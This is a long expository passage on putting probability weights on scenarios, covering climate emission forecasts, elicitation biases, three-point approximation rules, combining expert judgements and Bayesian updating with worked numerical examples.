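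Rennert and colleagues (2022) needed expert judgements to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage that one more tonne of CO₂ does. This damage depends on how much else people emit, so they had to average over many possible futures. According to an appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, the interviewers also asked the experts calibration questions, and the analysts scored how well the experts' stated uncertainty matched the correct answers. The analysts could then compare a combination of the judgements that gave more weight to the better scorers with one that weighted everyone equally.

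This improves on simply trusting experts because it penalises those who are overconfident. It still assumes that someone who judges her uncertainty well on questions with known answers will also do so for emissions many decades ahead, which nobody has been able to test.

### Extrapolating and modelling emissions

Liu and Raftery (2021) split emissions into population, income per person and carbon per unit of income, as in Kaya's identity, and used statistics to project each part forward. *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2021) reports the median of their forecast without the Paris Agreement as about 850 billion tonnes of carbon between 2015 and 2100, or about 3,100 billion tonnes of CO₂, since a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO₂. The weakest assumption in any such forecast is that patterns in past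 data will persist.

Srikrishnan and colleagues built a small model of the world economy, in which cleaner energy technologies gradually replace dirtier ones. They fitted it to long historical records of population, income and emissions, and ran it with different assumptions about how much fossil fuel remains and how soon carbon-free energy will spread. Their median projection was about 4,400 billion tonnes of CO₂ emitted between 2018 and 2100, with a 90% range of about 2,600 to 6,600 billion.

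The two studies differ in informative ways. In the forecast by Liu and Raftery, income per person grows by 1.8% a year and carbon per unit of income falls by 1.9%. In the model of Srikrishnan and colleagues, the figures are 1.2% and 1.0%. Over 82 years these small differences add up:

1.018^82 × 0.981^82 ≈ 0.90,

1.012^82 × 0.990^82 ≈ 1.17.

So emissions per person fall by about 10% in one case and rise by about 17% in the other. The study with slower economic growth has higher emissions because it also has slower technical progress. The totals alone don't show that the studies differ on both economic growth and technical progress.

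Srikrishnan and colleagues put the chance of exceeding the total emissions of SSP5-8.5 at less than 1%. But their model doesn't allow coal's share of the energy supply to grow again, as it does in SSP5-8.5, so the low probability comes partly from this assumption. They also used the judgements that Ho and colleagues had collected, so agreement between the two studies isn't independent evidence.

Moore and colleagues (2022) modelled climate policy, which most other studies hold fixed. In their model, policy responds to developments in society and the climate instead of following a path that the modellers choose in advance. This directly addresses the objection that emissions depend on human choices. However, it requires numerical estimates of how strongly public opinion and governments react, and there are few historical cases on which to base them.

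Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, also forecast policy, in two ways. The first starts from economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon. An earlier version, *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, used 5,905 such estimates from 207 studies. An economist who thinks a tonne of CO₂ does a lot of damage should favour deep cuts, so the spread of estimates implies a spread of recommended policies. Governments do much less than economists recommend, and Rebonato and colleagues adjust for that gap. The second uses the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing a probability distribution that fits what is known, such as the limits on what is technically and financially feasible, while assuming as little else as possible.

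Both routes led to median warming of 2.8°C to 2.9°C by the end of the century, with a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C. SSP5-8.5 came out as improbable but not negligible. The weakest assumption is that the gap between advice and action will stay about the same. If governments suddenly took the advice, or abandoned the policies they have, the adjustment would be wrong. Maximum entropy doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to supply the limits and the average. Gay-García and Estrada, who had proposed the same principle earlier, accepted in *Objective probabilities about future climate are a matter of opinion* that nobody can find the "true" probabilities this way.

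### Comparing the results

| Study | Policy assumed | Quantity | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigley and Raper | No climate policy | Warming, 1990–2100 | 3.1°C | 1.7–4.9°C (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mild at best | CO₂ emitted in the year 2100 | 58 billion tonnes | Middle half of a typical expert's distribution is 52 billion tonnes wide |
| Liu and Raftery | Without the Paris Agreement | CO₂ emitted, 2015–2100 | 3,100 billion tonnes | |
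| Srikrishnan and colleagues | Policies already in force | CO₂ emitted, 2018–2100 | 4,400 billion tonnes | 2,600–6,600 billion tonnes (90%) |
| Rebonato and colleagues | Forecast as part of the study | Warming by 2100 | 2.8–2.9°C | 35–40% chance of more than 3°C |

These figures can't simply be averaged, because they use different units and most are conditional on little or no new climate policy. Only Rebonato and colleagues, in the last row, estimate what governments will do. To get an overall probability from the other rows, a reader would also have to estimate how likely weak policy is.

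Careful people have differed widely over SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of the previous generation. In 2021 Srikrishnan and colleagues recommended it as one of two better baselines for studying climate risk. In 2026 the committee chose a High scenario with about a quarter less CO₂, so SSP3-7.0 now lies above every scenario in the new set. Even the median that Srikrishnan and colleagues calculated is higher than the total for High, after allowing for the six extra years it covers. Neither side has been proved wrong, since 2100 is far away and policies have changed since 2021. But a planner who had adopted the 2021 weights would have needed to revise them substantially within five years.

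The weights did prove right about very high emissions. Experts consulted in 2016 and 2017 already thought that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 were improbable, even with mild policies. Their judgment was available about a decade before the committee dropped the scenario, and it could have appeared beside every graph that used SSP5-8.5.

### Why counting scenarios doesn't give a probability

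Modellers have published hundreds of emission scenarios, but the collection may not be a representative sample of possible futures. A feature found in 70% of the scenarios in a database does not necessarily have a 70% chance of occurring.

Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios*, provides a good test of this idea. Zhang took 126 scenarios from six modelling teams and calculated how quickly the world cuts its carbon intensity in each one. Carbon intensity here means the CO₂ emitted per unit of energy. Zhang summarised each scenario by fitting a smooth curve,

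u(t) = u_max × (1 – e^(–θt)),

where u(t) is the fraction by which carbon intensity has fallen t years after 2010, u_max is the largest fall in any of the scenarios, and θ is the speed. The largest fall is about 1.52, or more than 100%, because in some scenarios people eventually remove more CO₂ from the air than they emit. Setting u(t) to one half gives the time needed to halve carbon intensity:

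t = –ln(1 – 0.5/1.52) ÷ θ ≈ 0.40/θ.

The median was 33 years. The European Union, which has cut its carbon intensity faster than any other region, took about 60 years to halve it from its 1965 level. Around 70% of the scenarios are faster than that.

The modellers produced these scenarios to fill in a grid. For each of five storylines about society, they tried to produce one scenario without a climate target and others that each met one of five targets, from weak to very strict. Rapid decarbonisation is common in the database because most of the grid consists of scenarios with targets. The modellers were working out what it would take to meet each target, whether or not they expected anyone to meet it. Because they did not draw the scenarios at random from possible futures, the 70% figure is not the world's chance of beating the European record.

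The frequencies also change whenever someone adds scenarios to the grid. Carbon intensity halves within 20 years in 31 of the 126 scenarios, or 25%. If each of the six teams ran four more scenarios with the strictest target, and carbon intensity halved that quickly in all 24, the share would rise to 55 of 150, or 37%, even though nothing in the world had changed. One team contributed 15 scenarios and another 24, so the second team's model already counts for more, whether or not it is better.

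Zhang also resampled the 126 scenarios thousands of times to see how much the median varied, and got a range of 27 to 38 years. This shows that the median doesn't depend heavily on a few unusual scenarios, but not how far it is from the truth, because every resample is drawn from the same 126 scenarios. Zhang advises caution in using the distribution to judge how likely a transition is, and describes it as a summary of the ambition in published scenarios. A bank that has picked three scenarios can use that summary to check whether all of them are unusually fast.

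The same caution applies to RCP8.5. About a tenth of the baselines that modellers had chosen to publish had higher emissions, which put RCP8.5 at the 90th percentile, but this did not mean that a world without climate policy had a 10% chance of exceeding it.

### Users who want weights

Investors have been among the most insistent critics of unweighted scenarios. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks and investors use to look for weaknesses in their portfolios. Like the IPCC's scenarios, they have no probabilities. EDHEC-Risk Climate Impact Institute, part of a French business school, says leaving them out makes historical sense for scenarios that began in policy work but is "of no use to financial planners". It argues that a long-term investor has no "safe way to be wrong", because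 too much caution can cost her as much as too much risk.

Scenarios without probabilities still have some use. A supervisor can ask whether a bank would survive a sudden rise in carbon taxes without knowing how likely the rise is, but she needs at least a rough idea of its likelihood to decide how much capital the bank should hold against it.

In *Why We Need Climate Scenario Probabilities and How to Get Them*, Rebonato (2024) points out that investors normally measure risk with tools such as Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall. Value-at-Risk at the 95% level is the loss that a portfolio has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Expected Shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Calculating either one requires probabilities. In an invented example, a pension fund loses 2% of its value in a mild scenario, 8% in a medium one and 30% in a severe one.

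| Weight on the severe scenario | Weight on the medium scenario | Value-at-Risk | Expected Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 8% | 25.6% |
| 6% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Raising the weight on the severe scenario from 4% to 6% almost quadruples the Value-at-Risk, yet none of the methods above is precise enough to distinguish those two weights. Expected Shortfall changes much less, so it is the safer choice when the weights are this uncertain. An investor who demands probabilities should also check how much her decision depends on their exact values.

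Some modellers want weights too. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Harvey that the IPCC and the wider field had left users to judge how likely scenarios were, which had made RCP8.5 easy to misunderstand. She said scientists increasingly wanted clearer statements of each scenario's likelihood, especially for the extremes. Morris also defends studying worst cases, comparing it to buying insurance against an unlikely disaster. The comparison supports the case for stating likelihoods, because a homeowner can't tell whether £300 a year is a fair price for fire insurance without some idea of how often houses burn down.

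## How can weights be put on a small set of scenarios?

Most researchers who weighted emission scenarios began with a quantity, such as the CO₂ emitted in 2100, and asked how likely different amounts were. A planning team can do the same with a handful of scenarios. McBurney and Parsons (2002), in *Formalizing Scenario Analysis*, describe a suitable case, a company deciding in 1990 whether to offer mobile phone calls by satellite. Demand depended on how far ordinary mobile networks would spread and whether customers would want to use their phones beyond them. With invented figures, the company's planners could work in this order:

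1. Choose the quantity that matters most to the decision, here the number of satellite subscribers in 2000.
2. Divide its range into regions at the points where the decision would change. If the company loses money below 500,000 subscribers and needs extra satellites above 2 million, the regions are low, medium and high.
3. Attach one scenario to each region, explaining how the market could get there.
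4. Keep a catch-all.
5. Ask people who know the market for the weights.
6. Check the weights against each other and against the same people's other estimates.

The catch-all is for futures that the nearest story describes too badly to be a guide, even though every possible number of subscribers falls in one of the three regions. For example, 3 million people might subscribe just as governments withdrew the company's radio frequencies. The number would be high, but a plan based on the "high" story would fail.

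The example that McBurney and Parsons work through shows how weights go wrong without clear regions. In their first scenario, ordinary networks spread quickly and customers want to use their phones everywhere. In the second, networks spread quickly and customers are content with the coverage. In the third, networks don't spread but customers still want to use their phones everywhere. Demand for satellite calls is high in the first and third. The weights are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, which McBurney and Parsons allow because they divide by the total:

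(0.7 + 0.3) ÷ (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 0.59.

The 70% chance that networks spread seems to have been assigned in full to each of the first two scenarios. If they split it equally, each gets 35%, and the chance of high demand is 35% + 30%, or 65%. The scenarios also omit a fourth combination, in which networks don't spread and customers don't mind. If that gets half of the remaining 30%, the chance of high demand falls to 50%. McBurney and Parsons require scenarios to be distinct, to prevent double counting, but scenarios with different assumptions pass their test whatever the weights add up to. They accept that their conclusions may be sensitive to the weights.

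Dividing a quantity into regions also makes it easy to check an expert's probabilities against her median estimate. Suppose she gives the low, medium and high regions probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, leaving aside the catch-all. *Forecasting migration movements using prediction markets* describes how to turn such figures into one forecast by interpolating to the point with a 50% chance on either side. Here that point is 25/45 of the way through the medium region, at about 1.3 million subscribers. If she has separately given 800,000 as her median, she should reconsider one of her answers or the interpolation's assumption that probability is spread evenly across the medium region.

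### Equal weights, and the pull towards them

A team can assign equal weights without asking anyone, but the weights depend on how someone divided the future into scenarios. For example, splitting one of three equally weighted scenarios into two versions raises its total weight from 1/3 to 1/2.

People who try to give their own opinions make a milder form of the same mistake. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people lean towards giving equal probabilities to whatever events the questioner lists. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

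*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such an answer as a mixture of the person's real view and an equal share. A simple version is

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 – w) × belief,

where n is the number of regions and w is the strength of the pull. Suppose an expert really thinks "high" has a 10% chance, and w is 0.3.

| How the planners divide the range | Weight she gives "high" in total |
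|---|---|
| High, medium and low | 17% |
| High, and five smaller regions for the rest | 12% |
| Four smaller regions within high, plus medium and low | 27% |

Asking her twice, with different divisions, shows the pull toward equal shares, and if the model is right, two answers are enough to remove it. Her first two answers differ by 5 percentage points and the equal shares differ by 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, so w is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. Her belief is then (0.17 − 0.3 × 1/3) ÷ 0.7 = 10%. Real answers are too noisy to make this calculation very reliable, but a large gap between them is a good reason to talk to her again.

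In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) tested how much the wording of a question changes people's answers. They repeated four related experiments from 2003, this time with 603 Americans, and varied only the wording of each question. The median answer was about 24% when they asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and 15% when they asked how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The same people also read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job candidate's chances. Their median answer was 70% with one wording and 50% with the other. Most effects were smaller than in the original experiments. The wording made no clear difference to answers about share prices, or to people's choice between a certain $10 and a bet that might pay $50.

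Having money at stake doesn't reliably remove the bias. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) reports it in experimental markets on basketball and World Cup football, and finds signs of it in markets where traders bet on economic statistics. The researchers also studied 6.3 million starts in horse races. According to Caltech, bettors thought long shots had a better chance of winning when fewer horses were running, and they adjusted by more than the smaller field justified.

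The same bias affects the catch-all. If a team lists it beside three scenarios, people will tend to give it about a quarter of the weight, and if the team leaves it out, they will give it none. The team could instead ask about it separately, for example through the question of how often past scenario sets on similar subjects missed what happened.

### Three-point weights

Some teams start with an expert's percentiles instead of regions. Suppose an expert estimating the cost of a flood barrier gives £10 million as her 5th percentile, meaning she sees a 5% chance of a lower cost. Her median is £20 million and her 95th percentile is £60 million. The team writes one scenario for each of these three costs and needs a weight for each scenario.

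Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, recommend weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. They call this the extended Pearson-Tukey rule, because two statisticians, Pearson and Tukey, had proposed the same numbers in 1965 for estimating an average. The expected cost is

0.185 × 10 + 0.63 × 20 + 0.185 × 60 ≈ 25.6,

or £25.6 million. Equal weights would give £30 million, because they make the expensive extreme count for far too much.

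The weight of 18.5% is not the chance that the cost will reach £60 million, which the expert puts at 5%. It is a figure that makes three points behave like the whole curve. On a normal, bell-shaped curve, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations from the mean. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, should be 1 in these units. The rule gives

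2 × 0.185 × 1.645² ≈ 1.001,

while equal weights on the same points give about 1.80.

Keefer and Bodily tested the rule on 78 smooth curves with a single peak. On average it missed the true mean by 0.02% and the variance by 0.46%. A traditional project-planning formula missed the mean by 42%. That formula adds the lowest possible value, four times the most likely value and the highest possible value, then divides by six. These tests assume that the expert states her percentiles perfectly, but Keefer and Bodily note that people find the 5th and 95th harder to judge than points nearer the middle.

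Oil and gas companies often use the 10th and 90th percentiles instead. One of their rules goes back to a 1972 internal Exxon memo. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2013) compared several rules on about 2,800 curves of many shapes. These are its results for the bell-shaped curves.

| Percentiles | Weights | Average error in the variance |
|---|---|---|
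| 5th, 50th, 95th | 18.5%, 63%, 18.5% | 1.1% |
| 10th, 50th, 90th | 30%, 40%, 30% | 7.8% |
| 10th, 50th, 90th | 25%, 50%, 25% | 20.4% |

Hammond and Bickel conclude that the extended Pearson-Tukey rule is generally the best of the shortcuts, but they advise against using any of them for a U-shaped curve, where the extremes are more likely than the middle. The market share of a new fuel has such a curve if the fuel will win either most of the market or almost none. The rule would put 63% of the weight on a middling share, which is very unlikely.

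Keefer and Bodily found that the rule is also less accurate for distributions with a long tail on one side. When the 95th percentile is about five times the median, the rule understates the mean by only 1.5% but the variance by 37%. When the 95th percentile is about twelve times the median, the errors are 8% and 77%.

The rule also works poorly when a decision depends on a threshold. If the council has to borrow once the barrier costs more than £50 million, the three weights imply an 18.5% chance of borrowing. The expert's percentiles show only that the chance is between 5% and 50%. Someone would have to ask her directly about £50 million.

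None of these rules can weight a set of scenarios whose extremes are merely "plausible", because nobody has said which percentiles they represent.

### Cross-impact analysis

The number of judgements grows quickly when several uncertain quantities affect one another. Keefer and Bodily calculate that six such quantities, with three values each, require 729 assessments if the expert works through every combination. Cross-impact analysis reduces the work by having the expert assess pairs.

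Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, colleagues of Herman Kahn at RAND, devised the method. In the Battelle version that Millett describes, a team chose up to 24 "descriptors", trends or issues that mattered to its question, and listed two to four possible states of each by a target year. Experts gave every state a starting probability, then filled in a matrix with their judgments of how each state would affect the states of all the other descriptors. A program used these values to push each probability up to 1 or down to 0, which produced a complete scenario. It then grouped the scenarios it generated and reported how often each group occurred.

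This still requires a great deal of judgement. With 24 descriptors of three states each, there are 72 states, and each is paired with the 69 states of the other descriptors, so the matrix has 72 × 69 = 4,968 cells. Filling it in at ten seconds a cell would take nearly 14 hours. The program's final figures are the same experts' opinions reworked by a formula, with no new evidence, although they are called "a posteriori" probabilities. A group that occurs in 40% of the results has a 40% chance only if both the opinions and the formula are right.

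A smaller team can ask for conditional probabilities and check them by hand. Let B be a ban on new petrol cars and A a doubling of electricity demand. An expert gives the ban a 40% chance. She thinks demand has a 90% chance of doubling with a ban and a 40% chance without one. Her figures imply that

P(A) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

If she has already said that demand has a 50% chance of doubling, she has to change at least one of her figures. She could raise the 50% to 60%, cut the chance of a ban to 20%, or lower one of the conditional chances of doubling, to 65% with a ban or about 23% without one. The arithmetic can't show which figure was wrong, but it gives her colleagues something specific to ask about, which is much of what Millett wanted from numbers.

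*The Probabilities of Unique Events* reports that when people estimate the chance that two real, one-off events will both happen, they tend to average the separate chances. Someone who gives one event 60% and another 20% might therefore say 40% for both, although the answer can't be more than 20%. Estimates for combined events therefore often need to be checked against the smaller of the separate chances.

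If the expert settles on 60% for the doubling, her answers supply weights for all four combinations.

| | Demand doubles | Demand doesn't double |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 36% | 4% |
| No ban | 24% | 36% |

A planner who gave each box in this grid 25% would assign a ban without a doubling of demand about six times the probability that the expert does.

### Combining experts

When two experts give a scenario 10% and 50%, the plain average is 30%. Another method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives their geometric mean:

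√(1/9 × 1) = 1/3,

which is a probability of 25%.

The plain average makes sense if a planner thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. It also prevents one person from dominating the result. If the lower estimate were 0.1% instead of 10%, the average would still be about 25%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 3%. If one expert said zero, the geometric method would give zero whatever everyone else thought.

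A defender of the geometric method would answer that 0.1% is a much stronger opinion than 1%, and that the average almost ignores the difference. The geometric method also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before the planner combines their estimates or the planner combines them first. Suppose both experts see evidence that multiplies their odds by nine. Their estimates become 50% and 90%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 75%. Combining the original estimates first gives 25%, and applying the evidence to that also gives 75%. With plain averages, the result is 70% if the experts update first and 79% if the planner averages first.

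The geometric method's results depend on how the planners divide the future into scenarios, which is a drawback. With more than two scenarios, the usual approach is to take the geometric mean of the weights on each one and rescale the means to add up to 100%.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Second expert | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Plain average | 30% | 45% | 25% |
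| Geometric mean, rescaled | 32% | 40% | 28% |

The experts' views of "high" haven't changed, but the geometric method gives it a weight of 32%, instead of 25% when medium and low form one region. The plain average is 30% either way. Since the boundaries between scenarios are usually somewhat arbitrary, the plain average seems the safer default. The geometric method is more attractive for a single yes-or-no event, especially if the experts will keep updating.

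Neither method corrects for experts or models that share the same inputs. Five colleagues who have read the same report may provide little more information than one of them would.

### Rankings, ranges and bounds

A team that can't defend exact weights may still be able to rank its scenarios. Suppose there are three scenarios and no catch-all, and managers agree that medium is the most likely, followed by low and then high. Medium must then have a weight of at least 1/3, low at most 1/2, and high at most 1/3.

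This is sometimes enough to choose between two plans. Say that the first plan beats the second by £4 million in medium, but does worse by £2 million in low and £1 million in high. The managers can average these differences over the most likely scenario, then the top two, then all three:

4,  (4 – 2) ÷ 2 = 1,  (4 – 2 – 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33.

All three averages are positive, so the first plan has the better expected result under every set of weights that fits the ranking. This is because any such set is a weighted average of three cases: all the weight on medium, half each on medium and low, and a third on each scenario. If the first plan did worse by £5 million in the high scenario, the last average would be –£1 million, and the ranking alone would no longer be enough to choose between the plans.

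A ranking doesn't show how much more likely one scenario is than another. Weights of 34%, 33% and 33% give the same ranking as 98%, 1% and 1%. Rankings also depend on how the future is divided into scenarios. If the weights are 40%, 35% and 25%, splitting the most likely scenario into two of 20% each makes those two the least likely in the set.

Ranges hold more information, and they too need a coherence check. If the medium scenario has a weight of 50–70% and the low one 20–30%, together they take at least 70%, so the high scenario can't have more than 30%, even if its stated range runs up to 50%. The pull towards equal shares also affects ranges. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper probabilities both shift with the number of possibilities they have in mind.

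A team that disagrees about a probability range may still agree on one end of it. If a flood barrier is worth raising whenever the chance of high emissions is above 5%, a team that agrees the chance is at least 8% can decide to raise it without agreeing on the upper end. Such bounds can also hold even if the weights are somewhat wrong. McBurney and Parsons call a claim "probable" if the scenarios that support it hold at least half the total weight. High demand for satellite phones is probable by this definition whether its scenarios hold 65%, 59% or exactly 50% of the weight, though 50% only just qualifies. But the company would need a more precise estimate to decide how many satellites to launch.

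## How should the weights change as evidence arrives?

A team that has agreed on weights will soon learn something that bears on them. Bayes' rule shows how to get from a scenario's prior to its posterior, which is its weight after the evidence:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all the scenarios).

The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that scenario were true.

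Suppose a team has four scenarios for AI, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The team also chooses an indicator, something observable that it names in advance as evidence for or against particular scenarios. The indicator is whether, by the end of next year, an AI system can complete most of a fixed set of software projects that would each take a skilled person a month. In this example a system does so, and all the figures are invented.

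| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 15% | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 2% |
| Slow | 35% | 0.2 | 0.0700 | 19% |
| Continue | 35% | 0.5 | 0.1750 | 47% |
| Accelerate | 15% | 0.8 | 0.1200 | 32% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.3725 | 100% |

The result was four times as likely under "accelerate" as under "slow", so the odds of "accelerate" against "slow" rise fourfold, from 15:35 to 60:35. "Continue" still has the largest weight because it started so far ahead.

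The total, 0.3725, is the probability that the indicator would appear, based on the team's own figures. If the deadline had passed without it, the likelihoods would have been 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the posteriors about 23%, 45%, 28% and 5%. A team that updates only when something happens will therefore drift towards its more eventful scenarios. Averaging the two possible posteriors for "accelerate", weighted by the probability of each result, gives its original weight of 15%. If the team expects the next piece of evidence to raise a weight on average, it should raise that weight now.

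The likelihoods are judgements too. The team should write them down before it sees the result, because afterwards anyone can find a reason why their favourite scenario predicted it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A month later, a second laboratory tests the same system on its own set of month-long projects and reports that the system completes most of them. If the team applies the same four likelihoods again, "accelerate" rises from 32% to about 49%, and "slow" falls from 19% to 7%.

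That would be right only if the two results were independent within each scenario. But both tests measure nearly the same ability, so a system that passes one will probably pass the other, however fast AI is progressing. To update on the second result, the team needs the probability of a pass given both the scenario and the first pass. Suppose this is 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for the four scenarios. The weight on "Accelerate" then rises only from 32% to 34%. If passing the first test guaranteed passing the second, the second result would not change the weights.

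To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the team can ask how surprising a new result would be to someone who already knew the earlier ones. Likewise, an expert who chose her priors after hearing about the first test has already taken it into account and shouldn't update on it again.

### Choosing indicators that separate the scenarios

Early evidence often changes the weights very little because the scenarios haven't had time to diverge. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 30% a year in one scenario and 40% in another, and each reading has a typical error of about 10%. After one year the two curves are 8% apart, so a reading exactly on the faster curve favours that scenario by about 1.3 to 1. After five years they are 45% apart, and a reading on the faster curve favours it by nearly 1,000 to 1. Real scenarios stand for ranges of growth rates, so they separate more slowly.

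In the extreme case, two scenarios agree for decades, as the High and High-to-Low emission scenarios roughly do. Measuring emissions in 2035 won't help much in choosing between them. A planner would have to look for something that differs earlier, such as whether governments are passing the laws that a later fall in emissions would require.

A useful indicator is more likely under some scenarios than others and has a reasonable chance of both appearing and not appearing. One way to measure an indicator's usefulness is by how much knowing its outcome would reduce the team's expected Brier score. With a weight of 15% on "accelerate", the expected score for that scenario is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Knowing whether the software indicator appeared would reduce it to about 0.110 on average, so the indicator resolves about 14% of the uncertainty.

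A more dramatic event might have a likelihood of 0.05 under "accelerate" and 0.001 under each of the other three scenarios. Because of that fifty-fold difference, seeing the event would raise the weight on "accelerate" to 90%. But the event has less than a 1% chance of happening, and if it doesn't happen the weight barely moves. On average, learning whether it happens resolves only about 4% of the uncertainty.

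### Clusters of short-run questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Scenarios cover a wide range of futures but are hard to score, while forecasters do best on precise questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock would tie clusters of short-run questions to each scenario, so that the answers help show which future is approaching.

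In 1990, planners at the company deciding whether to offer satellite phone calls could have asked three questions to test the scenario in which ordinary mobile networks spread quickly. Would ten European countries have digital networks by the end of 1992? Would the price of a handset halve? Would rival operators agree to carry each other's calls abroad? These questions are invented, but anyone could have answered them within a few years.

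A cluster can be useful before its questions have answers. If news leads forecasters to raise the chance of the software indicator from 37% to 60%, the team can average the two possible posteriors for "accelerate" with the new chances:

0.6 × 32% + 0.4 × 5% ≈ 21%.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this extension of Bayes' rule for cases in which people become more or less sure of something without learning it for certain. It works here only if the news affects the scenarios' weights solely by changing how sure people are about the indicator.

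Using a question cluster requires forecasting short-run events and judging how strongly those events point to one scenario or another. Tetlock's earlier research shows that some people do the first well, but not that anyone can do the second. The questions in a cluster also tend to share causes, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether planners who use clusters end up with better weights.

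### Conditional trees

Researchers have at least partly tested a related method. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, worked backwards from a distant outcome to the events that would most change people's minds about it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe the result as a simplified network of events, each with an estimate of how much it would raise or lower the outcome's probability.

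They illustrate it with an infection. Learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the probability that she is infected, and then learning that she has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. If the probability starts at, say, 10%, it falls to 5% and then rises to 17.5%.

The outcome in the study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, who named events that would substantially change their estimates. The interviewees considered each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how a yes or a no would change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

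From those figures, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the average share of each forecaster's uncertainty that a question would resolve. They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in forty. Among questions with later dates, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

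The new questions could beat the popular ones fairly easily, because people often choose questions on those websites for their own interest, not as clues to something else. The scores were also low in absolute terms. The best new question resolved 6.3% of the uncertainty, and the best popular one resolved 0.3%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the highest score was 3.6%, for a question about AI systems restricting the rights or property of many people in one country.

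The scores also depend on how eight people expected their views to change, in forecasts that took them a minute at most. Nobody knows yet whether they will change their minds as they predicted, or whether doing so would make their forecasts more accurate. The institute proposes to check whether they do change their minds as predicted when the questions come due from 2030. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews, and the researchers recommend a smaller version for most purposes.

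### A future that nobody has described

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every scenario, including the catch-all, but it is hard to say how probable a given test result would be in a future that nobody has thought of. Titelbaum (2024) gives an example from physics. General relativity makes definite predictions, but it isn't clear what to expect from an experiment if all one knows is that the theory is false.

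The British statistician George Barnard raised this difficulty with Leonard Savage in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces. Barnard doubted that anyone could list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Savage was content to add "something else" to the list, though he admitted that the probability of the data under that hypothesis would be vague.

To see how much that vagueness matters, suppose the team had kept 10% for a catch-all and reduced its other priors by a tenth. If the software result was impossible in every future the catch-all covers, the catch-all falls to zero and "accelerate" gets 32%. If the result was certain in all of them, the catch-all rises to 23% and "accelerate" gets 25%. Either way, "accelerate" is about 1.7 times as likely as "slow". The team can therefore use the evidence to rank the named scenarios even when it doesn't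 show how much probability they should get in total.

Ranking them can be badly misleading when none of them is right. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe an inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. Comparing the two hypotheses gives

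0.2^5 ÷ 0.01^5 = 3,200,000,

so she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about three times in 10,000. She then thinks of a third explanation, that the test strips were contaminated and would always show positive. Had she given that a prior of just 0.1% and split the rest equally, its posterior would have been about 86%.

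The inspector had no likelihood for the catch-all, but she could see that the evidence was very improbable under both hypotheses on her list. A planning team can watch for the same sign, but a precise result can be improbable under every scenario just because it is precise. The team should therefore ask whether the result falls outside every scenario's expected range. If it does, the team should look for a missing scenario before it reweights the others.

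Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and model a person who expects to discover something she can't yet imagine. In their theory, we can infer from her choices how likely she thinks such a discovery is. This gives the catch-all a probability, but doesn't give the likelihood of any particular test result under it.

### Adding a scenario midway

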